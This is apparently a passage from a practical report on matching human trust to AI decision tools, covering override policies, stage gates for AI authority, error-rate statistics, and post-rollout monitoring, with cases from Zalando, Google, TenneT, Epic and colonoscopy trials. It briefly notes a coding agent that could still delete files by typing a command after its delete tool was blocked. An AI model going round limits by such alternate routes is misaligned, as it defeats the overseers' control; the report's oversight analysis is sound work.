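Penda made a similar trade-off when it decided which problems should trigger a red alert. Early versions of the tool gave too many red alerts about details missing from patients' histories. These details were often reasonable to ask for, but collecting them all would have changed clinicians' work too much. Penda therefore relaxed the rule, accepting that the tool would not flag some omissions so that clinicians would keep reading the more serious alerts.

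The screen has to make clear when the tool has deliberately given no advice. Before Korom and colleagues added the green tick at Penda, clinicians waited in case an alert was still on its way. A pump planner might take a blank space to mean that the pump is healthy. A message such as "No recommendation: old sensor" would prevent that mistake.

### When to limit overrides

If people's overrides do more harm than good, an organisation could stop allowing them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two field experiments in which Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tested this. An algorithm sets Zalando's discounts separately for each country. Managers who specialise in a type of clothing can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one, but they choose the same discount for every country. They may know about a fashion trend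 that the algorithm has missed, or they may overlook differences between countries.

Before the first experiment, the researchers used the algorithm's forecasts to predict how each proposed override would affect the profit margin. They included only the half with the worst predicted effects, covering about 32,900 products in 12 countries. They randomly selected clusters of these products and blocked overrides on them for 15 days without telling the managers. In the second experiment, which covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, they blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted effect.

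| Overrides blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The half predicted to be worst | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| All of them | +14% | −39% | −38% | No significant change |

The second row covers only products for which managers had made changes. For these products, blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, as in the first experiment, but this time the gain wasn't statistically significant. Zalando would therefore do better to block only the overrides with the worst predictions than to block all or none.

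The gain of 237 percent sounds enormous partly because the starting profit was probably small, since without blocking, some products in the first experiment would have made a profit and others a loss. Managers also sometimes discount clothes to clear excess stock, and blocking those discounts left more clothes unsold. Both experiments ended after about two weeks, too soon to show how much Zalando later lost on those clothes.

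The researchers used the algorithm's own forecasts to predict the quality of each override. In the experiments, these predictions separated better overrides from worse ones on average, although the method seems unfair to a manager who overrides a price because the forecast is wrong. Other companies would need a similar test to know whether their own predictions do the same.

The pump plant can use its override records in the same way. Blocking every override would erase crew A's small lead over the tool. But suppose its planners justify 40 of their 111 overrides by saying the pump was recently rebuilt, and only 10 of the 40 turn out to be right. Blocking only those 40 overrides would raise the crew's score from 859 to 879, worth another €40,000 a year.

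Even then, the plant shouldn't block them automatically. A wrong price usually costs money, but a pump failure can injure someone, and the planner may know something about a particular pump that the category "recently rebuilt" leaves out. The plant could ask a second planner to review these overrides instead. Because a missed failure does far more harm than a needless inspection, it could reserve that review for cancellations, and planners should be free to add inspections if the crew has time. The plant should tell planners about the rule, because secretly reversing their decisions would give them good reason to stop making any.

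### From symptom to remedy

The plant can use its records of what planners saw, what they decided and what the crew found to choose a remedy:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Planners make the same decisions as they did during the silent trial | The advice arrives too late, or they don't see it | Record when it appears on the screen, speed it up and show it before planners commit to a plan |
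| Planners use the tool much less after a visible mistake | They judge it by one case | Explain the mistake, show the full record and allow small adjustments |
| Most overrides go in the same direction | Planners are following an old rule or pursuing another goal | Agree on the goal and show planners their results beside last year's |
| Overrides of one kind usually turn out to be right | The tool lacks information that planners have | Add the information, or withhold advice in those cases |
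| Overrides of one kind usually turn out to be wrong | Planners are relying on a mistaken rule of thumb | Show them the results and have a second person review those overrides |
| Planners follow wrong advice as readily as right advice | They accept it without forming their own view, or can't tell the difference | Ask for a first answer where the tool is weak, and give them something to check |
| Planners follow confident advice that is often wrong | The confidence scores don't match the results | Recalculate the scores, especially for disagreements, or remove them |
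| Planners stop opening alerts that are usually correct | Too many alerts tell them nothing new | Interrupt them only for serious problems |
| Decisions get worse when the list is long | Planners are overloaded | Shorten the list and put the costliest risks first |

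## Deciding when to give the tool more scope or authority

Once the planners at the invented plant use the advice well, managers will want to extend it to more pumps or let the tool book some inspections on its own. By then, several people will want to agree for reasons that have little to do with safety. The vendor wants a larger contract, the project's sponsor has promised savings, and the planners are tired of approving routine checks. A stage gate protects the decision from these pressures because the plant sets the conditions for expanding the tool's role before anyone knows whether the tool will meet them.

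### Writing a stage gate

A gate should cover one class of decision, because a tool's mistakes may be harmless in one class and dangerous in another. The plant might consider three kinds of authority:

| The tool may | Likely harm from a mistake | Condition for granting it | What suspends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a check with a handheld vibration meter | The crew wastes a few minutes | Three months of advice, during which the crew had time for every check | A backlog of checks |
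| Book a pump opening | The crew wastes some hours, and a healthy pump is out of service | A year of advice in which openings of that type of pump saved more than they cost | A booking for a pump with no working standby |
| Take a pump off the week's plan | A failing pump goes unnoticed and could injure someone | A serious-error rate below 1 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence | Any serious error |

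A *serious error* here is a recommendation to leave a pump alone when it has a fault that could injure someone. The plant has to count all of these errors, including those that planners overruled, because nobody will overrule them once the tool acts alone.

The plant manager should make the decision, since the manager answers for any injury. A safety engineer from outside the project should be able to veto it. The vendor and the data team should supply the figures but have no vote. The planners should confirm that they could take the work back at short notice. Legal duties of human oversight may also limit what the manager can approve.

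The plant should be able to withdraw authority faster than it grants it, but a single error doesn't always justify moving the tool back a stage permanently. Suppose the plant accepts one serious error per 1,000 decisions for some class of pump. Even a tool that exactly meets this limit has a 63 percent chance of making at least one serious error in a year of 1,000 decisions. A sensible rule is to suspend the authority on the day of the error, find the cause, and restore the authority only after testing the repair. The tool goes back a stage if nobody can find the cause or if the errors exceed the number the plant agreed to accept. The next section covers slower declines, which are harder to notice.

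### Schemes for clinics and security teams

Published schemes for staged authority differ in which parts of the gate between stages they specify. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes three levels of authority for medical software. At the first, the AI looks for discrepancies and alerts staff. At the second, it proposes wording and priorities for a person to review. At the third, it may act directly in a few clearly defined uses, under continued supervision.

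The conditions for moving up a level are general, such as "confirmed reliability" for the second level. A hospital would have to decide what error rate counts as reliable and how many cases are needed to show it. Staff see alerts from the first level on, so the scheme starts at what this report calls the walk stage, and a hospital would need to run a silent trial first.

Zabolotnii and colleagues point out that if an AI system raises too many false alarms, the people who review its output can't keep up, and supervision gets worse. They propose that cheap models screen everything, stronger models judge the doubtful cases, and people see only what remains. The pump plant's gate should cover this problem too, and a simpler way is to make reviewers' capacity one of its conditions, as in the first row of the table.

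*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) is more specific about who decides and what counts as evidence. In its scheme for AI that writes searches of a company's security records, an engineering review board decides whether the system remains a proof of concept, moves to shadow mode or goes into controlled production. The evidence gets stronger in steps: software tests, replays of past data, simulated attack exercises, shadow-mode results and finally production monitoring. A company that has only tested the software can't claim that it helps analysts.

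The searches can't change anything, so they are much safer than software that disconnects computers or disables accounts. De La Cruz and colleagues still put limits on them, because a broad search can expose private data or run up a large bill, and a misleading summary can send an analyst in the wrong direction. The pump tool's vibration checks also need limits, because although each is harmless, a hundred in one week would take the crew away from repairs.

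Neither scheme comes with results showing that organisations using it make fewer mistakes. De La Cruz and colleagues state that their work shows the design is plausible but does not prove that it works in companies. The pump plant can borrow the clinical scheme's distinction between kinds of authority and the security scheme's board and types of evidence, but it has to work out the numbers itself.

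### What a clean record can support

Suppose the tool makes a serious error in a share p of decisions. If decisions are independent, the chance of seeing none in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If there have been errors, the bound is higher:

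| Serious errors | Decisions | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate may be far below the bound of 0.3 percent. But at 0.3 percent, the plant would expect three serious errors a year, so a clean year can't rule out three in the next. To support the limit of 1 in 10,000, the plant would need about 30,000 clean decisions, which would take 30 years at 1,000 a year. By then it would have replaced most of the pumps and probably the tool as well.

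Even these figures are optimistic if most of the decisions carry little risk. Suppose only 60 of the year's 1,000 decisions concern pumps that carry acid. If the tool made no errors on those 60, the upper bound on its error rate for acid pumps is about 5 percent, not 0.3 percent. If only five of those pumps had faults and the tool flagged all five, it could be missing up to 45 percent of such faults. A gate for acid pumps should therefore require a minimum number of real faults caught as well as a minimum number of decisions.

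The plant's counting method can also let an unreliable tool pass the gate. Suppose the gate requires 300 decisions in a row without a serious error, and the count restarts after each one. A tool that makes serious errors in 1 percent of its decisions has only a 5 percent chance of passing on the first attempt. But if the count can restart indefinitely, the tool will eventually pass, after about 1,940 decisions on average. The plant can prevent this by counting every such error since the current version started.

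Requiring a spotless record also excludes good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, well within a limit of 0.3 percent, has only a 37 percent chance of a year without errors. The plant could instead allow one or two errors and collect more cases, which would make the decision slower but fairer.

### Confidence from past safe operation

Companies usually start by running a system on a small scale and expand its use while nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) analyse this practice mathematically for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*. They conclude that it is sound under the right conditions, but that it supports moderate confidence about the near future rather than proof of a very low accident rate.

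A simplified calculation for the pump plant shows how this works. Before the tool acts alone, engineers examine its limits and are confident to a degree θ that serious errors are impossible. If they are mistaken, serious errors occur at some constant rate p that nobody knows. After n clean decisions, the chance that the next m are also clean is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The plant doesn't know p, so it uses the value that gives the lowest result. That value is neither very high nor very low, because if p were high, an error would probably have occurred already, and if it were very low, the next decisions would probably be free of errors anyway.

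Suppose the engineers are 50 percent confident at the start. After 1,000 clean decisions, there is at least a 97 percent chance that the next 100 will be clean, and at least an 83 percent chance that the next 1,000 will be. If the engineers start out 90 percent confident, the minimum for the next 1,000 rises to 97 percent. If they start with no confidence, the calculation gives no useful minimum, however long the record.

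This supports expanding in steps that are small compared with the record so far. It also shows how much depends on the engineers' initial confidence, which has to come from something other than the clean record, perhaps from testing the limits on the tool's actions.

### What can fill the gap

The plant does not need 30,000 clean decisions if it restricts the tool to reversible actions. If the tool may only add vibration checks, a wrong decision wastes a few minutes, and the planners can cancel it. The gate can then allow a much higher error rate. Dropping a pump from the plan is reversible too, but only if somebody notices in time.

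Hard limits do a similar job. The booking software could refuse any request that involves an acid pump, cancels a planner's inspection or takes the total above ten checks a week. Engineers can test these limits by sending forbidden requests, and the limits work even when the model's estimate is badly wrong.

A limit has to cover every route to the same result, though. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent at a Brazilian software company. The developers found that blocking the agent's tool for deleting files was useless while the agent could still delete them by typing a command. The pump plant could make the same mistake by barring the tool from shutting down a pump but letting it schedule a pump to be opened, since the crew has to shut a pump down to open it.

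A second check can also reduce the rate of serious errors. Suppose a clean year shows that the tool makes them in at most 0.3 percent of decisions, and someone with a handheld meter checks every pump that the tool wants to drop from the plan. If 100 tests on faulty pumps show that this check misses at most 3 percent of faults, the combined rate is

0.3% × 3% = 0.009%,

or about 1 in 11,000. That meets the limit with 1,100 cases instead of 30,000. The plant can be only 90 percent confident of the result, because either of the two bounds could be wrong. The multiplication is also valid only if the tool and the meter fail for unrelated reasons. A loose sensor wouldn't affect the handheld meter, but a seal that fails without vibrating would get past both.

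Thirty similar plants could collect 30,000 decisions in one year. Pooling these records works if the plants have similar pumps, sensors and ways of recording faults. Otherwise, the average can hide a dangerous site. Even if all 30 plants have a clean year, each plant's own record supports only an upper limit of 0.3 percent on its error rate. The stronger pooled claim depends on the plants being alike, which someone should check before combining the numbers.

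The question of how much scope or authority to give the tool arises again whenever the site, the planners or the model changes. A new site may have older sensors. New planners haven't learned where the tool is weak, so its good record may not continue if it was partly due to experienced planners. A new version of the model may fail on pumps that the old one handled well.

The plant can avoid starting over with each new version by running it on the stored cases and comparing its recommendations with the old version's. If they differ in 40 of 1,000 cases, engineers can study those 40 and then run the new version silently for a while. The comparison is less useful if the vendor trained the new version on the same cases, since it may do well on them without having improved on others.

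### Google's cooling system

Google moved a tool from advice to automatic control within about two years. Google (2016) used sensor records from its data centres to train neural networks that predicted how efficiently a building would run. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the system could reject settings likely to break operating limits. In a test at a live data centre, staff switched the recommendations on and off. The company reported a 40 percent reduction in cooling energy and a 15 percent reduction in overhead, the energy the building uses for anything other than computing.

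By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the idea of direct control came from the operators. They had learned useful practices from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand.

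Under direct control, the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends the best permitted ones to the data centre. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The system estimates its uncertainty and discards actions in which it has low confidence.
- Two separate layers check each action, one against limits that the operators set and one against the data centre's own limits.
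- The cloud software and the equipment on site stay in constant communication.
- Continuous monitoring looks for broken safety limits.
- If the system breaks a limit, control switches automatically to a neutral state.
- The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
- The ordinary rule-based controls remain available as a backup.
- Operators can override the system at any time.

Google also kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. It planned to widen the range later. The energy needed for a given amount of cooling was 12 percent below past levels at launch and about 30 percent below them after nine months.

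The 40 percent saving with advice and the 30 percent saving with automatic control don't show that advice saved more. The 40 percent figure comes from switching recommendations on and off at one site, and the 30 percent figure from a comparison with earlier years, using a different measure and tighter limits. Gamble and Gao don't compare the two arrangements at the same site, and they don't report how often the system broke a limit or operators took over.

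Google wanted automatic control because of the operators' complaint, but that complaint isn't evidence that automatic control was safe. The argument for safety depends on the mechanisms, and it is fairly good because a poor setting usually wastes some energy, the system can correct it five minutes later, and a conventional controller is ready to take over. One system also makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so it would reach 30,000 in 104 days. But consecutive decisions are similar and far from independent, and 104 days of operation in winter provide little evidence of how the system would perform in a heatwave.

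The best later evidence comes from ordinary buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar algorithm on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, flats and a clinic. They alternated days between the AI and the existing controller to allow for the weather. The AI used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the other site. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the AI kept occupants comfortable about as reliably as the old controller, but describes the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

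Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so no version had a record longer than a day. They tested the procedure for producing new versions and the limits on what any version could do. The procedure discarded actions that the model predicted would take the building outside its comfort limits. This didn't guarantee that the building would stay within them, because the predictions could be wrong, and the team sometimes had to adjust the procedure by hand. A plant whose vendor updates the pump tool often would likewise have to write its gate for the updating procedure rather than for a single version.

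There is still little public evidence of how well such systems perform over many years. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that in 2025 its data centres used 9 percent as much energy for overhead as for computing, but gives no separate figure for what AI-controlled cooling contributed. Gao and a colleague from DeepMind founded Phaidra in 2019 to sell similar controls to industry. The company claimed to have several very large customers but wouldn't name them, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Alums From Google's DeepMind Want to Bring AI Energy Controls*. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings aren't always comparable and may be of little use in predicting what another operator would save. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence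 from real use.

### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has kept its tool at the advice stage. Power lines can overload when, for example, solar parks produce more than the lines can carry. Operators can sometimes relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside a substation, which reroutes the power, but there are too many combinations for people to examine. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that searches these combinations and shows operators a choice of plans for the next day. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) calls the software the first tool of its kind in real control rooms.

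The first version covered nine substations. For each plan, the screen shows how heavily the lines would be loaded in each hour, both normally and if any one component failed, and how much switching the plan requires. Fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. The operator makes the final choice and may know things the software didn't take into account.

TenneT also limits the software to suggesting plans from a fixed shortlist, which the team updates about once a month after going through new plans with the operators. The software could have produced a new set every day, but the calculations were slow, and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar plan before they trusted it enough to use it.

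Researchers at TenneT and the Belgian grid company Elia Group have since turned operators' objections into rules. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) explain that they showed operators possible grid layouts and asked whether they would use each one and, if not, why. They then wrote the answers into the software as constraints. The pump plant could do the same with its override records. If planners keep rejecting inspections of pumps whose standby is out of service, the plant can add a rule to the booking software that blocks those inspections.

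In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) call the current arrangement "AI-assisted full human control". They would consider sharing decisions between operators and the AI only after GridOptions has sufficiently demonstrated its reliability, robustness and explainability. They don't say how much would be sufficient, and they acknowledge that the tool's reliability and uncertainty still need to be measured. Their condition is a good reason to wait, but it isn't yet a stage gate because nobody could tell when it had been met.

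A clean record would take a long time to become useful evidence. If operators used one plan every day for a year without a serious error, the upper bound on the daily rate of serious errors would still be about 0.8 percent, or three bad days a year. An overloaded line can set off further failures and, at worst, a large blackout that nobody can quickly undo. Google's data centres, by contrast, could fall back on an ordinary controller within minutes.

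Keeping people in control also has drawbacks. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, watched eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts. The operators spent much effort comparing forecasts with live readings, because they are responsible for the result and the forecasts, updated only every one to three hours, were often out of date. This checking left the grid at risk for longer. Their complaint was much like that of Google's operators, but the better remedy here would be fresher forecasts and fewer separate screens, which would save effort without giving the tool any authority.

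The tool's limits are also partly technical. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) write in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* that its calculations are too slow for anything but day-ahead planning, and they are studying faster methods. TenneT's caution isn't unusual. Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, found that similar tools elsewhere were still in test environments or gave control rooms only limited support.

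### When users approve more readily

Google's operators asked for more automation, while users of programming agents often give the agent more autonomy themselves. Zup's agent has two settings. In approval mode, a developer must confirm every file edit and command, though the agent can read files freely. In autonomous mode, it works with few interruptions. Pinto and colleagues observed that developers started in approval mode and switched to autonomous mode as they grew more confident, each at their own pace. Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Code, described in the first section, found a similar pattern.

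Developers' switch away from approval mode is some evidence that the agents work well. Developers see the results and have to repair the damage, so they would probably switch back if the agent kept breaking their code. Because they could have kept using approval mode, their switching is stronger evidence than a questionnaire would be. Experienced users may also supervise differently, for example by watching the work and stopping it when it goes wrong instead of confirming each step.

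A developer's own experience with an agent is poor evidence about rare, serious errors. Suppose an agent takes a destructive step once in 10,000. A developer who has approved 1,000 steps has about a 90 percent chance of never having seen it happen. The developer's confidence would grow in the same way if the rate were one in a million, but the difference could matter a great deal to a company with hundreds of developers.

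People also stop checking because checking is tedious. Neither the developer nor the company learns anything when the developer approves commands without reading them. Pinto and colleagues don't report error rates before and after the switch, so we can't tell from their account whether developers had good grounds for it. They describe the switch as unstructured, and ask whether a system could instead adjust oversight to the difficulty of the task, the agent's past success and how easily someone could reverse the action.

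Suppose planners at the pump plant must confirm each inspection the tool proposes, and their approval rate rises from 80 to 98 percent over six months. The tool may have improved, or the planners may have stopped checking the proposals. To see whether the planners catch mistakes, the plant can compare how often they approve proposals that turn out to be right with how often they approve ones that turn out to be wrong. If both rates are 98 percent, the approvals provide no protection, and the planners' time would be better spent elsewhere.

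That still wouldn't justify removing the approval step everywhere. The developers at Zup had a single switch for approval, so when they came to trust the agent with small edits and turned approval off, it could also run risky commands. The plant can drop the confirmation only for vibration checks, once they have passed their gate. For pump openings, it can replace the confirmation of every booking with a careful review of a few, chosen at random or because the pump is dangerous. In each review, the planner has to look at the readings and write down a decision before seeing the tool's.

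## Keeping trust matched to performance after rollout

A tool passes a stage gate with specific pumps, planners and software versions. The trust people formed during the earlier stages can later become outdated. The tool may get worse as conditions change, people may check it less after a long run of good advice, and they may lose the skill to check it.

### The tool gets worse

*Drift* is a decline in a tool's performance that occurs when its cases no longer resemble the ones it learned from. At the invented pump plant, a new brand of bearing might vibrate more even when in good condition. The tool would then start flagging healthy pumps, even though its software had not changed.

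The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of a widely used tool that performed worse than expected, though drift only partly explains why. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released it in 2018 to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The model raised alerts in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. Michigan's result wasn't unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found a combined AUROC of 0.65 across 922,754 cases.

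That gap came from how sepsis was defined and timed, not from drift. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model's predictions could therefore count as correct even when clinicians already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. A hospital could have found the same problem in a silent trial before anyone saw an alert.

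COVID-19 changed hospital conditions in spring 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients but 43 percent more alerts, and Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. The study didn't measure the alerts' accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But even correct alerts can burden staff who have no time to act on them.

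Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four health systems that had each tuned it to their own records. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and at every site it beat the old version, which ran silently beside it. Yet with cut-offs that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis.

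Even those figures may overstate how well the model performs from a nurse's point of view. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported 0.86 for the second version when it counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when it counted every score the model produced. By the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. A monitoring report should measure performance in the unit that staff deal with.

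### People stop checking

*Complacency* here means watching an automated system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also reviewed automation bias, in which people overlook problems the system didn't flag or follow its wrong advice. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. Telling people to stay alert is therefore a weak safeguard, as is requiring a second signature from an equally busy colleague.

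Newer studies of AI tools are consistent with this pattern. Wrong suggestions from ChatGPT misled even physicians with training in AI, as described earlier. El Arab and colleagues list signs of automation bias among the post-development failures reported in studies of clinical AI. These studies don't show how users' checking changes over months of good advice, so the evidence that it gradually declines still comes mainly from older research.

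Complacency costs little while the tool works well, which makes it easy to miss. Suppose the new bearings make the tool wrong in 50 cases a year that it and the planners used to get right. Crew A, which catches 60 percent of the mistakes that only planners can spot, would catch 30 of them. Crew B, which catches 10 percent, would catch five:

| | Right decisions before drift | Right decisions after drift | Net yearly return after drift |
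|---|---|---|---|
| Always following the tool | 850 | 800 | −€20,000 |
| Crew A | 859 | 839 | €58,000 |
| Crew B | 843 | 798 | −€24,000 |

If crew A slipped into crew B's habits during a good year, the plant would make 16 fewer correct decisions, and probably no one would notice. When the bearings changed, it would make another 45 fewer correct decisions, and the tool would no longer pay for itself.

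### People lose the skill to check

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. As part of a trial, the software was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did many examinations unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

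In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. That is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

Other things might explain the drop. The researchers didn't assign patients at random to the "before" and "after" groups, and the groups differed in sex and in how many patients were sedated. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the scope, which can strongly affect how much they find. The average number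 of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Doctors who had got used to on-screen marks might also have searched less carefully on days without them, which would be complacency rather than lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7 percent of examinations in the first phase and 30.0 percent in the last. Less experienced endoscopists found one in more of their examinations while they had AI (39.5 percent, up from 31.9), but showed no significant gain or loss after it was removed.

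The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it very little and had little to lose. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times (0.53 to 0.89) for the Polish doctors. A moderate decline would fit both results, though the studies counted different kinds of growth.

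Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but the evidence for it is thin. If the decline in the Polish study was real, the obvious remedy of regular practice without the software didn't prevent it, since nearly half of the colonoscopies recorded after the software arrived were unaided.

### The feedback problem

The plant can notice any of these declines only if it knows which recommendations were right, and a successful tool makes that harder to find out. Suppose the tool flags 100 pumps, 30 of which would break down within a month without repairs. The crew opens all 100 and repairs what it finds, and only 2 break down, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged pumps. In the records, the flagged pumps look safer than the others. A manager might conclude that the warnings were false alarms, and if a vendor retrained the model on those records, the model could treat strong vibration as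 a sign that a pump is safe.

The crew's findings inside the pump help show whether a warning was correct, but they can mislead in the other direction by making warnings look more accurate than they are. A crew that expects a fault may replace a slightly worn bearing that would have lasted for years, and the plant then counts the warning as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues faced the same problem because their definition of sepsis required clinicians to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. Sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed near their historical levels, which suggests the effect was small.

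The most direct solution is to hide the tool's advice for a random 5 percent of the plant's decisions, about 50 a year, and later compare the stored recommendations with what happened. If crew A is right 86 percent of the time with the tool and 78 percent without it, it would make about four fewer right decisions a year, costing the plant about €8,000. The estimate of the tool's accuracy would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the plant could detect a collapse in accuracy but not a slow decline.

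Hiding a warning is unacceptable where it could lead to an injury. The plant can no longer defend withholding warnings as it did in the silent trial, so pumps that carry acid have to stay out of the sample. The Polish clinics could switch their software off because colonoscopy without AI was still ordinary care. The American health systems considered it unfeasible to run both sepsis models silently because they depended on the models for patient care.

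For dangerous pumps, the plant can gather evidence by doing more instead of less:

- The crew can keep opening a random sample of unflagged pumps, as in the silent trial.
- The crew can measure wear on a fixed scale before learning whether the tool flagged the pump.
- Planners can keep giving a first answer in some cases, which measures their skill without withholding a warning.
- When the vendor retrains the model, it can treat a repaired pump's future as unknown instead of recording the pump as healthy.

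### A monitoring routine

The plant already records what planners saw, what they decided and what the crew found. For monitoring, it should also store the tool's version, the sensor readings and any repairs. Without a record of repairs, nobody can later tell whether a working pump was healthy all along or had been repaired.

| How often | What to check | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Late lists, missing or frozen sensor readings | Any late list, or a sensor that stays silent for a day |
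| Every month | Share of pumps flagged, share of advice overruled | A figure outside its usual range |
| Every three months | Missed failures and needless inspections by type of fault, and planners' catch rate on stored cases | A clear fall for any type of fault |
| Every year | Results of the random sample, planners' unaided accuracy, net return | A return below zero, or a simpler method that does as well |
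| Immediately | Serious errors, new software, new types of pump, sensor or bearing | Any of these |

The monthly figures give the earliest warning because they can be calculated before anyone knows who was right. How often to check them depends on the number of decisions. If the tool normally flags one pump in five, the weekly count will vary between about one and seven by chance alone, which is too much variation for it to be useful. Over a month of 83 decisions, the count should usually fall between 9 and 24.

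Large hospitals can react faster. Across the 24 hospitals that Wong, Cao and colleagues studied, the share of patients with alerts stayed at 9 or 10 percent for eight weeks before COVID-19. A trigger at 12 percent, chosen with hindsight, would have gone off two weeks after the first case, at least a week before Michigan paused its alerts. A trigger like this can only start a review, because it doesn't show whether the model or the patients have changed.

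A drop in overrides is just as ambiguous, but replaying stored cases or inserting a few deliberate errors can help show whether planners are still checking the tool's output. The plant should keep adding recent cases to the stored ones, or planners will be practising on faults from several years ago.

Planners could practice without the tool by making the whole plan themselves one Monday a month, then comparing it with the tool's list before sending out the crew. Reviewing the differences, and later the crew's findings, gives them feedback that unaided work alone wouldn't. But these sessions are too few to measure small losses of skill. The Polish researchers needed 1,443 examinations to detect a drop of six points, and even then the confidence interval was wide.

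El Arab and colleagues found that organisations could act on monitoring more easily when they had linked it to a way of correcting the problem. At the plant, each trigger should have a named person who must respond and can switch the advice off that day.

### Announcing changes and retiring the tool

An update can suddenly make what planners have learned about the tool out of date. Both versions of the sepsis model give scores from 0 to 100, but the same score means something different in each. Michigan's evaluation of the first version used an alert threshold of 6. With the second version, the threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. A nurse who had learned to worry about a 6 would have to relearn the scale.

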